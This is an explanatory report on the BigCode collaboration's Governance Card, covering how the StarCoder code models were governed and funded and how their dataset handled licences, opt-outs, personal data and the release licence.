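# The BigCode Project Governance Card

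## What the Governance Card is and how BigCode was run

BigCode is an open research collaboration that builds large language models for computer code, which can finish a half-written function or write one from a description in English. Its hosts are ServiceNow, which sells software that large organisations use to run their internal operations, and Hugging Face, which runs an online platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The two companies announced the project on 26 September 2022. A month later they introduced The Stack, a dataset of source code from the code-hosting site GitHub, and the collaboration then trained two generations of models on it. SantaCoder, released in December 2022, had 1.1 billion parameters (the numerical values a model learns in training) and worked in Java, JavaScript and Python. StarCoder, released on 4 May 2023, had 15.5 billion parameters and worked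 in more than 80 programming languages. BigCode reported that on a range of coding tests StarCoder matched or beat the available version of Codex, a code model that OpenAI offered only as an online service. A third generation, StarCoder2, came out in 2024.

On the day of StarCoder's release, the collaboration published *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (2023), an account of how it had organised itself. The card has nine authors, from ServiceNow, Hugging Face and The Alan Turing Institute, the United Kingdom's national institute for data science and AI. They are Sean Hughes, Harm de Vries, Jennifer Robinson, Carlos Muñoz Ferrandis, Loubna Ben Allal, Leandro von Werra, Jennifer Ding, Sebastien Paquet and Yacine Jernite. Six of them belonged to the project's leadership or core team, so this is an insiders' account. The nine wrote it so that the general public could learn what choices the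 project had made and the organisers of future open projects could borrow from it.

The card has two parts. The first covers the project's structure: its goals, organisation, decision process, funding and resources. It also lists three social concerns the project set out to weigh: the consent of the people who wrote the code, privacy, and software safety and security. The second part covers the decisions about data and models, which concern consent, privacy and how to release the models.

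The Governance Card's name echoes that of the model card, a standard document that describes one AI model's uses, limits and test results. The Governance Card covers the whole project, including the dataset and models, and a reader would consult it to find out who chose the data, who paid, and who could overrule whom. BigCode used both kinds of document. The licence on its models requires anyone who shares a modified version to supply a model card at least as good as the original. The Governance Card mentions no such requirement for itself.

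The BigCode Project Governance Card begins its case for disclosure by arguing that papers on code models often left out much of the development process, which made outside scrutiny difficult and kept all but a few rich laboratories from taking part. For example, BigCode set out to equal Codex without being sure that the model OpenAI sold was the one described in its paper.

### Two versions of the card

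BigCode put the card on Hugging Face on 4 May 2023 and worked on it in public. The edit log, BigCode's *governance-card* (2023), has eleven entries for that day. In one of them, Hughes added a note calling the card a "living document" that would evolve with the project and gain more detail. Edits over the following days dealt with data collection and SantaCoder's carbon emissions. In December 2023 the authors posted a second version to the preprint server arXiv, presenting it as a snapshot.

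BigCode stopped updating the living version of the card early. When an archive stored the file list of BigCode's *governance-card* in July 2024, the card had been changed 21 times in all, most recently about a year earlier to add a link to the StarCoder announcement. A copy of the text from September 2024 still lists 675 participants, in the present tense and without a date. By then, *Name of the Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced StarCoder2, had put the membership at more than 1,100. The two totals may not count quite the same people, since the card separates 675 participants from 629 members of the research community, but the gap is too wide for that to explain.

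The missing material matters more than the outdated number. The September 2024 copy doesn't mention StarCoder2, the partnership with the software archive Software Heritage that supplied its data, or the new rule about which files to admit. The card was written to record governance decisions like these. Both versions therefore describe BigCode as it stood in spring 2023, and the arXiv version is safer to cite because it dates its participant count to 4 May 2023. The project has not replaced the card. In July 2026, its governance web page, *Organization*, still referred readers to the card for details.

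### Who decided what

The idea came from Harm de Vries of ServiceNow Research, who raised it with Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, in Utrecht. De Vries took inspiration from BigScience, an open collaboration that Hugging Face had launched in 2021 and that produced BLOOM, a multilingual language model with 176 billion parameters. The two companies then made a research collaboration agreement that covered preparing and releasing training data, training models on it, studying why large training runs become unstable, and building tests for code models. An early milestone was a 12-billion-parameter model that would match Codex on two standard sets of programming problems, HumanEval and APPS. By the public announcement, the planned size had risen to about 15 billion parameters.

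ServiceNow had also started work several months before the launch. Its staff listed active GitHub repositories (the folders in which developers keep their projects), downloaded them, filtered out large files and duplicates, and detected the licence on each. The two companies had therefore chosen the project's purpose, main data source and technical target before outsiders joined.

A steering committee then ran the project, setting research strategy and publication goals and overseeing every working group. As BigCode describes it, de Vries led the committee for ServiceNow and Leandro von Werra for Hugging Face. A core team supported the committee. Its original members were Wolf, Ben Allal and Muñoz Ferrandis from Hugging Face, and Hughes, Denis Kocetkov and Raymond Li from ServiceNow. Yacine Jernite, Armel Randy and Joel Lamy-Poirier joined later.

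Working groups and task forces sat below the steering committee, and the Governance Card says that all technical governance took place in them. Of the project's 48 channels on Slack, a workplace chat service, 25 belonged to task forces, 7 to working groups, 3 to the steering committee and 13 to the community at large. If members could not agree on a question, the lead of the working group held a facilitated discussion. As a last resort, the steering committee gave its views and broke the tie.

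Applicants needed a professional research background and time to commit, and BigCode generally expected them to belong to an academic or industrial research organisation. Members had to follow a code of conduct and understand the project's rules on intellectual property, and could then join any group. They could also propose a new group and lead it, if the steering committee approved. The project invited some outside experts to particular discussions, and they probably make up most of the 46 participants it did not count as members of the research community. Members came from 62 countries, with 222 in the United States, 60 in India, 36 in the United Kingdom, 35 in Canada and 30 in Germany.

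BigCode calls this arrangement open governance, in the fairly modest sense that anyone in the community may join any group and contribute to its work and decisions. The claim looks fair in that sense. The organisers held two public webinars in the first three months and opened the live dashboards of their first training runs to everyone. Outside specialists in legal technology also identified 193 types of permissive licence (licences that allow almost any reuse), which helped The Stack grow from 3 to 6.4 terabytes within about five weeks.

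Nothing in the Governance Card indicates that members had power over the hosts, though the phrase could also suggest this. The card describes no elections to the steering committee, no terms of office, and no way to appeal the committee's decisions or replace its leads. It names the two leads but no other committee members. The hosts also controlled the GPU clusters (banks of the specialised chips that train AI models) and the platform that stored the results. Dissenters could copy the released work and develop it separately, as in other open-source projects, but training a rival to StarCoder would have taken hundreds of GPUs. Developers whose code was in The Stack had no place in the structure unless they were also researchers, though they could ask for their code to be removed.

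One of the hosts, ServiceNow, also had a commercial use for the models. Lozhkov and colleagues mention a ServiceNow text-to-code product built by further training StarCoderBase, the general version of StarCoder. ServiceNow credited it with a 52% rise in developers' productivity. None of this shows that the company shaped any decision to suit its products, but a governance document would normally declare such an interest, and the card doesn't state either host's product plans.

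The BigCode Project Governance Card lets a reader reconstruct the official process for making decisions, but it reports no disputed decision, so it is hard to know how that process worked under strain. It does not say whether the steering committee ever used its casting vote, or how a committee with one lead from each company would settle a disagreement between the two. It says that performance goals and social concerns "did sometimes result in trade-offs", but gives no example. It often explains why the project made a choice, such as on licences, but not who argued for something else.

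Authority over the project may soon shift because the chipmaker Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, as Huang (2026) announced in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*. In December, Nvidia still expected to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

### What it cost

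The Governance Card lists the project's costs to help public and private institutions judge what such work takes. It gives the largest ones as quantities rather than sums of money. Staff of the two companies contributed the equivalent of 6 full-time employees for the duration of the project, and BigCode estimates that volunteers contributed at least as much. The card does not define the duration. If it was the time from the announcement to the release of StarCoder, a little over seven months, the staff put in about 44 person-months and the volunteers at least the same. Spread over some 600 people, the volunteers' minimum comes to about a day and a half of work each, so either the true figure was well above the minimum or most members did very little.

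The BigCode Project Governance Card gives the cost of only two items. ServiceNow spent about $6,000 on a meetup for more than 75 members in New Orleans, alongside the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in December 2022. Hugging Face paid $39,000 to crowd workers who labelled personal data in samples of code.

Computing must have cost far more. SantaCoder was trained on 96 older Nvidia V100 GPUs in ServiceNow's cluster. In September 2022 the organisers planned to train the large model there too, but they ended up using 512 newer A100 GPUs in a Hugging Face cluster. The BigCode Project Governance Card gives no reason for the switch, though the difference in capacity is an obvious one. StarCoderBase took 320,256 GPU hours, or about 26 days if all 512 GPUs ran throughout. At one dollar per GPU hour, a round figure used only for scale, that run alone would cost seven times as much as the meetup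 and the labelling together. An institution considering a similar project would have to estimate the computing and salary costs itself.

The BigCode Project Governance Card is more exact about carbon. It multiplies GPU hours by the average power of each GPU to get the electricity used, then multiplies that by the carbon intensity of the local grid (the emissions per unit of electricity). It also multiplies by power usage effectiveness, which accounts for cooling and other data centre overheads. The card assumes a value of 1.2, which adds a fifth to the estimate.

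| Step | SantaCoder | StarCoderBase |
|---|---|---|
| GPU hours | 14,284 | 320,256 |
| Average power per GPU | 0.30 kW | 0.28 kW |
| Electricity | 4,285 kWh | 89,672 kWh |
| Carbon intensity (kg CO2e per kWh) | 0.029 | 0.15495 |
| Emissions before overhead | 124 kg | 13.89 tonnes |
| Emissions with overhead of 1.2 | 149 kg | 16.67 tonnes |
| Total printed in the card | 124 kg | 16.68 tonnes |

The StarCoderBase total is correct to within rounding, but the SantaCoder total is a sixth too low because the Governance Card states the overhead factor and then leaves it out of the sum. The missing 25 kilograms are trivial compared with StarCoderBase's footprint. A contributor had revised this calculation on 9 May 2023, but the error was still there in December.

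Location affected emissions much more than the slip did. SantaCoder's electricity came from the grid in Montreal, while StarCoderBase trained in an Amazon data-centre region in the western United States, where each unit of electricity produced more than five times the emissions. Using the same 89,672 kWh in Montreal would have produced about 3.1 tonnes. The totals exclude data processing, trial runs and the extra training on Python code that turned StarCoderBase into StarCoder. That extra training used 35 billion tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads) on top of the original trillion, so in proportion it would add roughly 0.6 tonnes.

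Some other errors matter because people may rely on the card as a record. The BigCode Project Governance Card gives the year as 2022 for two events that happened in 2023: a meeting on 1 February with the European Parliament's Innovation Lab, and the release on 20 March of version 1.2 of The Stack, the version used to train StarCoder. Those dates would put both events months before BigCode existed. The order of the timeline shows the correct year, but someone who copied a single entry would not notice the mistake.

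The Governance Card also gives two sizes for the unfiltered dataset, 92 terabytes in the passage on costs and 102 terabytes in the passage on data access. These could be the same quantity in different units, since 102 decimal terabytes equal about 92.8 of the binary units that many computers also call terabytes. The card does not explain the difference. Both numbers, like both wrong dates, appear in the Hugging Face version and again in the arXiv version seven months later.

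## Whose code was used: the licence rule and the opt-out

*The BigCode Project Governance Card* describes the project's position as "between implicit and explicit consent". BigCode used code only from repositories with an open licence, rather than all the code publicly visible on GitHub, because developers who attach such a licence usually want other people to reuse their work. Many of them had chosen their licences before code models existed, so BigCode also let them opt out by asking for their code to be removed, though it didn't ask each developer for permission first.

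The stricter alternative was opt-in, which would have required BigCode to get each owner's agreement first. Li, Ben Allal and colleagues (2023) wrote in *StarCoder*, the paper that introduced the model, that explicit consent is difficult to obtain at this scale. That is hard to dispute, since millions of repositories were involved. But this difficulty doesn't show that owners would have agreed, so the case for BigCode's approach depends on how well a licence signals willingness and how well the opt-out works.

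### The licence filter

*The Stack* (Kocetkov, Li and colleagues, 2022) explains how the filter worked. Public records of GitHub activity gave a licence for 26.4 million of the roughly 137 million repositories that ServiceNow had downloaded, and the team ran licence-detection software on the rest. About 82% of all the repositories had no detectable licence. A repository passed the filter only if every licence found in it was on a list of permissive ones. For 30 popular programming languages, the filter reduced 29.6 terabytes of code to 3.1.

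BigCode left out copyleft licences such as the GPL, which require derived works to carry the same terms, because supporters of these licences had objected that code models and their output would break those terms. The first release mistakenly included three weaker copyleft licences (MPL, LGPL and EPL), which covered less than 0.5% of the Python data. BigCode removed them in version 1.1 and from then on relied on a list from the Blue Oak Council, which classifies software licences.

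Training only on permissively licensed code lowered performance. Kocetkov and colleagues trained models of 350 million parameters on Python code, some on everything they had collected and some on the permissive part alone, and gave each model 100 attempts at every problem in HumanEval. After the team had removed near-duplicates and leaked test questions from the training data, the model trained on all the code solved 45.5% of the problems and the permissive one solved 36.0%. The gap was smaller on another test, MBPP, at 58.3% against 54.7%. The permissive model still roughly matched a Codex model of similar size on HumanEval. The Governance Card mentions this kind of trade-off between performance and social concerns but gives no example.

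### Attribution

According to the Governance Card, BigCode kept only licences without an attribution clause, a term requiring anyone who reuses the code to credit its author. BigCode reasoned that nobody could guarantee that users of a model would credit the right training data in the way the author intended.

The licence lists in Kocetkov and colleagues' paper contradict this. They include MIT and Apache 2.0, which both require people who redistribute the code to keep its notices, as well as CC-BY, a Creative Commons licence named for its attribution requirement, and BSD-3-Clause-Attribution. Perhaps BigCode meant only clauses that require prominent credit, for example in advertisements, but the later list includes such licences too, including MIT-advertising. The card also contradicts itself, because the dataset's terms of use, as the card summarises them, require people who download The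 Stack to obey attribution clauses.

The error affects nearly the whole dataset. Among the most common licences that Kocetkov and colleagues detected, the permissive ones covered about 18.9 million repositories. Only two of these, the Unlicense and CC0, do not require credit, and they covered about 0.67 million repositories, or less than 4%. BigCode would therefore have lost almost all of The Stack if it had applied the rule as written. By the card's own reasoning, BigCode could not promise most developers the credit their licences required.

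BigCode offered a search tool for tracing generated code back to its source, with one version released alongside SantaCoder and another alongside StarCoder. According to Li and colleagues, the StarCoder version first quickly checks whether the output appears in the training data. It then searches an index of that data for the likely source, so that the user can look up the licence and add any credit it requires. BigCode also kept the unfiltered collection, which only the project's stewards can open, partly to trace licences and authorship later.

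The tool is useful, but the person using the model has to check for matches, and someone who uses StarCoder inside another product may never see the tool. A match also helps only if The Stack records the file's correct origin, and a later audit of version 2 found that it often does not.

Developers disagree about what their licences require here. In *Opt out of HuggingFace's "The Stack"*, a discussion on the forum for NixOS, an open-source operating system, one participant argued that the MIT licence plainly permits any use, so people who object should choose another licence. A second replied that the permission depends on keeping the copyright notice, which is lost in training. A third pointed out that this duty covers only copies and "substantial portions" of a work, and doubted that a model would often reproduce that much. The search tool deals with near-copies, where the case for credit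 is strongest, but doesn't help an author who wants credit for code that a model learned from without copying.

### How a developer opts out

To opt out, a developer starts with "Am I in The Stack", a web page that BigCode released on 15 November 2022. They enter a GitHub username to see which of its repositories are in the dataset. In the original process, the developer then filled in a form, accepted an invitation to a private repository and opened a request there, which BigCode checked by hand. The only option was to remove all of their public repositories from the dataset.

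BigCode simplified the opt-out process in March 2023. The page now has a link that lets developers file a request on GitHub, in two clicks if they are already logged in. The system checks that the username on the request matches the owner of the code. *Datasets*, BigCode's page of instructions, lets owners choose particular repositories and include their commits (saved changes) and issues (discussions of bugs and plans). BigCode stores approved requests so that it can leave the code out of later versions. People who download The Stack must agree to switch to the newest usable version, so the removals should in principle reach existing copies.

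Only the owner of a repository can ask for its removal. BigCode took this rule from GitHub, where owners control their repositories, and the rule makes requests easy to verify. It works less well for shared projects. The NixOS discussion began because a contributor wanted their work removed but had no authority to ask on the organisation's behalf. Another contributor wanted their own code to stay in, to make models better at Nix, the system's language, so any decision by the organisation will overrule one of them. Kocetkov and colleagues had planned to accept requests for single files, and possibly requests based on a person's contributions, but the instructions still cover only material in repositories that the person owns.

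### Who opted out, and why so few

Very few people had opted out by the time BigCode trained each of its models. *SantaCoder* (Ben Allal, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the figures for SantaCoder, and Lozhkov and colleagues give those for StarCoder2.

| Model | Deadline for requests | Who had opted out | What BigCode removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | 31 October 2022 | 9 people | 138 repositories |
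| StarCoder | 9 February 2023 | 44 people | Their repositories |
| StarCoder2 | 20 November 2023 | 91 users and organisations | 1,561 repositories, with 22,066 source files |

The files removed before StarCoder2 were roughly 0.003% of the 654 million the team had scanned for malware. Numbers this low could mean that developers agreed with the project, had not heard of it, or did not think a request was worth the effort.

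The Governance Card reports the best evidence for agreement, which comes from interviews and design workshops that BigCode members held with 50 people between January and March 2023. The participants were mostly from North America and Europe and included research scientists, software engineers and community managers. Most felt neutral or positive about the use of their permissively licensed code to train models, and all liked the lookup tool. They preferred to know about the use of their code and to have a choice, but nobody interviewed wanted to opt out.

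These people were unusually likely to be sympathetic. BigCode recruited them at The Alan Turing Institute, where one of the card's authors worked, and through The Turing Way, a community that writes a handbook on open and reproducible research. Others came from workshops at Open Data Day and the Mozilla Festival. The card does not say how many of the 50 gave interviews. Even if a random sample of 50 included no objectors, about 6% of all developers could still object, which would be far more people than had opted out. The research suggests that some well-informed developers are content with the arrangement, but it can't show how common that view is.

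BigCode also asked people who opted out in the first stage for their reasons. Some preferred opt-in, and some thought it unfair to use their code without paying them. Others worried that generated code might be traced back to them and expose them to legal liability. Some thought their code was too poor to train on, or had left personal details in it. The card does not give how many people gave each reason. The first two reasons are objections to the approach itself, so an easier opt-out would not address them. The 138 repositories removed before SantaCoder had all passed the licence filter, so their owners had chosen a permissive licence but still did not want their code used for training.

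Lack of awareness probably explains much of the low count. The SantaCoder deadline fell four days after the release of The Stack and two weeks before the lookup tool came out. BigCode also gives a later deadline of 15 November for the same version, but the tool came out only that day. For StarCoder, people had about three and a half months, with the slower process in place. BigCode announced the tool on social media, and again in December 2022, but the card mentions no attempt to contact the owners directly, so a developer who did not follow AI news would have had little reason to check.

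Opt-out requests may have increased later. In *Legal issue(s)*, a complaint posted on the dataset's Hugging Face page, arborelia wrote that version 2.0 did not honour requests from the previous year, and that these were most of the requests ever made. This is one developer's account, but it fits the idea that more people object once they hear of the dataset. The official counts are best read as a minimum number of objectors, and very little can be inferred from them about the millions of owners who did nothing.

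### Copies and trained models

Code may remain in the dataset even after a successful opt-out request. The card acknowledges that open licences let other people copy code into their own repositories, and that the original owner can't opt those copies out. The lookup tool doesn't solve this problem, since it searches by username and would list a copy under the copier's username.

Removing code also has no effect on models that have already finished training. A request made after February 2023, for example, came too late for StarCoder. The card describes removing specific information from a trained model as an unsolved technical problem, and the alternative was to repeat StarCoder's whole training run. arborelia had the same problem with StarCoder2. The lookup tool reported that their code was gone from version 2.1, but BigCode had trained StarCoder2 on version 2.0.1, which Hugging Face was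 still distributing.

### Code with no licence

For The Stack v2, released with StarCoder2 in 2024, Lozhkov and colleagues changed the rule to include files with no detected licence alongside permissively licensed ones. Under copyright law, code without a licence is normally "all rights reserved", so its author has given no general permission to copy it. The card's argument that an open licence signals a willingness to share cannot justify using these files. The opt-out was the only part of the consent policy that still applied to them.

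The new rule is also hard to reconcile with the continued exclusion of copyleft code. Lozhkov and colleagues left that code out partly because they were unsure how the copyleft community felt about training. They had no better evidence about how developers of unlicensed code felt, and copyleft developers have at least granted permission on certain conditions. The paper's passage on licences explains the exclusions but not why the team admitted unlicensed files. Some developers may have forgotten to add a licence or not known that they needed one, but there is no way to tell them apart in the dataset from those who meant to keep their rights.

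In the new training data, the team applied the opt-out to source code, issues, pull requests (proposed changes to a project) and some notebooks, but not to software documentation or Stack Overflow posts.

### Licence errors

A licence filter works only if the licence labels are right. Kocetkov and colleagues included a file in The Stack if at least one repository containing it had a permissive licence. They warned that a GPL file could therefore get in if a developer wrongly copied it into an MIT project.

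Katzy and colleagues (2024) checked the training datasets of several code models for such errors. *Do LLMs Provide Links to Code Similar to what they Generate?* (2025) reports that they found licence inconsistencies in all of the datasets, even though their creators had selected the code by repository licence.

In *Cracks in The Stack*, Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025) measured the problem in version 2. They used digital fingerprints computed from file contents to match 583 million files in The Stack to World of Code, a research archive that holds the change histories of nearly all public open-source projects. For every file that appeared in more than one project, they found the project that had it earliest and compared this with the origin listed in The Stack. Where the two differed, they compared their licences.

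About 90 million files, or 15.5% of the dataset, appeared in more than one project. For 67.4% of these, The Stack listed a project other than the earliest one. The two projects' licences also differed for 22.5 million files, 2.9 million of which came from projects with restrictive licences. Those 2.9 million files are only about 0.5% of the dataset, but about 130 times the number BigCode removed through opt-outs before StarCoder2. A smaller, more heavily filtered version of the dataset still had about 286,000 such files.

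These figures are estimates of risk, not counts of proven violations. Jahanshahi and Mockus gave each file the licence of its original project, although some files carry their own. Their method would also flag a developer who moved their own code to a new repository and changed the licence, which is legal. The finding about origins is more reliable, and it matters for attribution and consent. If The Stack lists a copied file under the wrong project, a search tool that relies on its records may credit the wrong person, and the real author may not find the file by searching for their name.

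In the same audit, about 62% of the copied files with a mismatched origin had no licence according to The Stack's labels. The share in the rest of version 2 may be different.

### The opt-out since 2023

BigCode planned to update The Stack every three months to remove newly flagged code, though it said the schedule might change with the volume of requests. If BigCode could no longer maintain the dataset, it planned to stop distributing the data in its current form and restrict its use, including for training new models.

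The project kept roughly to this schedule at first, with releases in October and December 2022 and March 2023, but the deadline for the next major version came more than nine months after the one for version 1.2. In July 2026, BigCode still stated the three-month plan on its instructions page and listed 1.2 as the newest version. It did not announce there the end of maintenance or any new restriction. Version 2.1 shows that BigCode did process some later requests, but *The Stack* "went years without an update", as the news article *Fresh Data for Coding Models* put it, before a third version came out in 2026.

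Hugging Face's code research team, not BigCode, made version 3. *The Stack v3* describes a collection of 224 million repositories that again includes files with no licence. Users must still follow the original terms, including attribution. The dataset also contains the text of the files, whereas version 2 supplied only identifiers for retrieving them from Software Heritage. Anyone who downloads version 3 has their own copy of the code, and code removed from the dataset later will stay in that copy unless they update it. The licensing notes for version 3 do not repeat the earlier requirement to update.

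Developers can still look up their code and file an opt-out request in 2026. Hugging Face says it applied opt-outs before the release and will remove more repositories before each patch release, but it gives no timetable. The dataset's changelog lists only version 3.0, so people who first learned of the dataset from that release are still waiting for a version without their code.

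## Personal data in the code and the terms of release

Developers often put their names and email addresses in source code comments, and some leave working passwords or access keys in files they publish. Ben Allal and colleagues ran BigCode's first detection tools over The Stack and flagged email addresses, IP addresses or keys in about 8% of Python files, 6% of Java files and 4% of JavaScript files. A model trained on these files could repeat such details to any user.

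BigCode removed personal data before training because there was no reliable way to delete specific details from a trained model. Li and colleagues also had in mind the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right to have data about them deleted. That right is hard to honour once a model has learned the data.

### Finding and masking the data

For SantaCoder, BigCode relied mainly on pattern matching, which looks for strings with the typical form of an email address, an IP address or a key. Twelve members labelled 400 files to test it. The tools found more than 90% of the email addresses but only slightly over half of the keys, and looser settings caught more keys but raised more false alarms. BigCode left names, usernames and passwords for later. The Governance Card reports that commercial detection software also did not meet the project's needs, so BigCode decided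 to train its own detector for StarCoder.

That required examples, so the team took 12,000 samples of code, each about 50 lines long, in 31 programming languages. Keys and IP addresses are rare in ordinary files, so more than half of the samples were ones that existing tools had flagged. The team picked the rest at random so that the labels would not simply reproduce what those tools detect. Workers then marked 22,950 items through Toloka, a crowd-work platform; there were 1,399 of them, in 35 countries. The team checked 300 of the files and found that the workers had caught 99% of email addresses and 91% of keys and passwords. They had caught only 53% of secret ID numbers, and the team dropped that category.

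The detector was StarEncoder, a small model with about 125 million parameters. The human labels included only 308 keys and 598 passwords, too few to train the detector well, so the team had two earlier models label another 18,000 files. It kept their key and password labels only where a word such as "key", "auth" or "pwd" appeared shortly before. The team trained StarEncoder first on these machine-made labels and then on the human ones. BigCode then ran it over the training data, which took 800 GPU hours, and replaced each name, email address, key and password with a placeholder, and each IP address with one of five invented ones.

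The card sums up the detector's performance as an F1 score of 90%. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged items that really are personal data, with recall, the share of real items that the detector finds. The formula is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which pulls the result towards the lower of the two. Li and colleagues give separate results for each kind of data:

| Kind of data | Items in the test set | Precision | Recall | F1 |
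|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 1,742 | 98% | 99% | 98% |
| IP addresses | 521 | 90% | 94% | 92% |
| Names | 1,298 | 86% | 97% | 92% |
| Passwords | 148 | 71% | 96% | 82% |
| Keys | 118 | 62% | 81% | 70% |
| Usernames | 346 | 52% | 75% | 61% |

The card does not explain how BigCode arrived at 90%. A plain average of the six F1 scores is about 83%, while an average weighted by the number of items is about 91%, so BigCode probably used something like the weighted average. Email addresses and names make up almost three-quarters of the test items, so the good results on them outweigh the weaker results on keys. The detector missed about one key in five, and more than a third of the strings it flagged as keys were something else.

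The new detector was still far better than pattern matching, which found 49% of the keys in the same test with a precision below 4%. Pattern matching had scored almost 80% for precision on the earlier 400 files. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to languages such as Go and C#, which the first test had barely covered. The new detector's scores could also change on unfamiliar code.

The card also says that BigCode trained the detector on "22,950 secrets". That is the number of items the workers marked, including the discarded ID numbers, and most of them were names and email addresses. Li and colleagues describe a training set of 12,390 human-labelled items, of which 561 were keys or passwords.

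The team deliberately left some personal data in. It did not mask usernames in code because the detector was poor at recognising them. It masked names only if they contained a space, so a first name on its own would remain. In GitHub discussions, it used pattern matching for email addresses, IP addresses and keys, and the detector only for names, so passwords apparently stayed unmasked. It replaced the usernames of participants in a discussion with numbers, but not the usernames of other people they mentioned.

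The process also masked too much, because it covered names in licence notices, where authors usually put them to claim credit. More than half of the names that the workers labelled were in these notices. BigCode had planned to treat them separately but dropped the distinction because the detector could not tell them apart well enough. A model that has seen a notice only with the name masked can't reproduce the credit that many licences require.

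### What the models still reveal

Li and colleagues acknowledge that StarCoder may still produce personal data. For *Unveiling Memorization in Code Models* (2023), researchers generated 20,000 outputs from StarCoder, ranked them by how likely they were to be memorised, and searched GitHub for the top 100. They confirmed that 75 were copies, one of which listed four cryptocurrency addresses and a contact email. The masking had replaced the email address with an invented one, but the cryptocurrency addresses were the originals. BigCode had never trained its detector to look for them.

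Later studies tested StarCoder2, for which Lozhkov and colleagues used the same detector. In *Decoding Secret Memorization in Code LLMs Through Token-Level Characterization*, Nie, Xu and colleagues (2024) collected 1,200 public files that contained access keys or similar credentials for services such as Google, Stripe and Slack. They cut each file off right after the credential's standard opening characters and had the model complete it. A small scoring program steered the model towards strings that looked memorised. They counted a generated credential as real if the service accepted it or they found it on GitHub.

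The largest StarCoder2 model, with 15 billion parameters, produced 210 real credentials. Four other code models produced between 95 and 358. StarCoder2 still produced 185 without the scoring program, so the result did not depend much on it. However, the credentials that the models produced most often were Stripe test keys, which developers use for trial payments, and an attacker without the original file would lack the lines that led up to the credential. The study still shows that many keys could be extracted despite masking. One likely reason is that the same key is often copied into several files. If the detector misses one key in five, a key that appears in ten files will probably survive in about two.

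Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi (2025), in *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?*, tested memorisation more broadly, using 1,000 passages of Java that each occurred more than three times in The Stack v2. Given 250 tokens of each passage, the 15-billion-parameter model reproduced the next 50 tokens word for word in 54.9% of cases. Further training on other Java code cut this rate to 23.5%. The rate for ordinary files would be lower, because models memorise duplicated passages most easily. The researchers also found many names and email addresses in the memorised text, but did not report how many.

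None of these studies compared a StarCoder model with the same model trained on unmasked data, so it is hard to say how much the masking achieved. *Leak It* (2026) does suggest that code was the right place to mask personal data. It tested Pythia, a family of general language models, on 500 training documents that contained an email address or phone number. The largest model tested reproduced the address or number exactly for 35.8% of the documents where it came after code or markup, compared with 12.1% of those where it came after prose.

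### Pay, speed and quality

The Governance Card describes the labelling as a balance between fair pay, time and quality. StarCoder's training could not start until the labelling was done. BigCode considered services with salaried staff but found that most would not say enough about how they paid people. Toloka's crowd workers could start quickly and in large numbers.

According to Li and colleagues, the average worker completed 206 tasks in 3.1 hours and earned about $27. That is about $8.70 an hour, or 13 cents for a task of just under a minute. Dividing the $39,000 that Hugging Face paid by the total hours gives a slightly higher rate of $9 an hour. Toloka waived its fees and advised the project for free, so another project would have to budget more for the same work.

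BigCode required an hourly rate of at least $7.30, just above the US federal minimum wage of $7.25. The rate also had to buy as much in the worker's country as $16.50 would buy in the United States, a figure BigCode took from the highest state minimum wage. At $7.30 an hour, the second condition is met only where prices are less than about 44% of the American level, so workers in the United States and other expensive countries were not eligible.

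This is a reasonable way to make a fixed sum worth more to the people who receive it, and it is more generous than promising only the local minimum wage. It also saved money, since the same work would have cost about $72,000 at $16.50 an hour. The average does not show whether slow workers earned the minimum, which would depend on how Toloka counted their time. When a survey asked workers if they would like to join a similar project, the average answer was 4.92 out of 5, but only 519 of the 1,399 workers completed the survey, and unhappy workers may have been less likely to do so.

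Quality suffered mainly where the task was hardest. Recognising an email address takes no training, but telling a secret ID from a harmless string of characters may require a programmer. With a smaller group of specialists, BigCode might have been able to keep the category it dropped, but they would have cost more per hour and probably taken longer.

### Why BigCode restricts the labels

Anyone who accepts the terms of use can download The Stack. The labelled samples come from the same dataset, but researchers must apply for them, and the maintainers approve requests case by case. The card says that approved users must uphold ethical and data protection standards, but it does not explain why the rules differ. The likely reason is that the labels turn scattered details into a list of names, passwords and keys that an attacker would otherwise have to search for. Withholding the samples from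 everyone would prevent other researchers from building better detectors, which BigCode wanted to encourage.

The restriction gives limited protection because the original files remain in The Stack and free tools can search them for keys. BigCode also released StarCoderData, the masked version that it used for training. This is the safer choice for training a new model, but comparing the two datasets would reveal what BigCode masked.

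### What the model licence allows and forbids

BigCode released StarCoder under the BigCode OpenRAIL-M licence, a revised version of the one it had used for SantaCoder. RAIL stands for "responsible AI licence". The licence lets anyone use, modify and share the model without paying royalties, including in commercial products, but it forbids certain uses. These include generating or spreading malware or anything else meant to harm electronic systems, and generating or spreading personal data in order to harm others. The ban on personal data depends on intent, so a company whose product accidentally reveals someone's email address would not break it.

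People who share the model, or a modified version of it, must put the same restrictions, or similar ones, into their own legal agreements. This works a little like copyleft because the terms pass to the next user, though the word "similar" leaves some room for them to change. People who share the model must also keep the model card, or supply a comparable or better one with a modified version.

BigCode published the text of the licence under a Creative Commons licence, so other developers can use it or adapt it for their own models.

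### The dispute over use restrictions

A licence that forbids certain uses is not open source under the standard definition, which the Open Source Initiative maintains. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) explains that the definition prohibits discrimination against "fields of endeavor". An approved licence therefore cannot allow a program to be used for medicine but not for weapons, or for security research but not for malware.

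BigCode largely avoids this objection because Li and colleagues call StarCoder "open-access", meaning that anyone can obtain the trained model. The card, however, says that the project releases its datasets, models and experiments "with permissive licenses", and the models are not permissively licensed in the usual sense.

The licence's restrictions are harder to enforce. Standard open-source licences rest on copyright, and Chae and colleagues doubt that copyright covers a model's weights (its learned parameters), because it normally requires a human author. If they are right, a developer might have to sue for breach of contract and show that the user had agreed to the terms. American courts have been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to. OpenRAIL-M is easier to enforce than a separate usage policy because its restrictions are part of the licence. But BigCode has no practical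 way to see what people do with StarCoder on their own computers, and the card doesn't name anyone to look for violations or describe a procedure for dealing with them.

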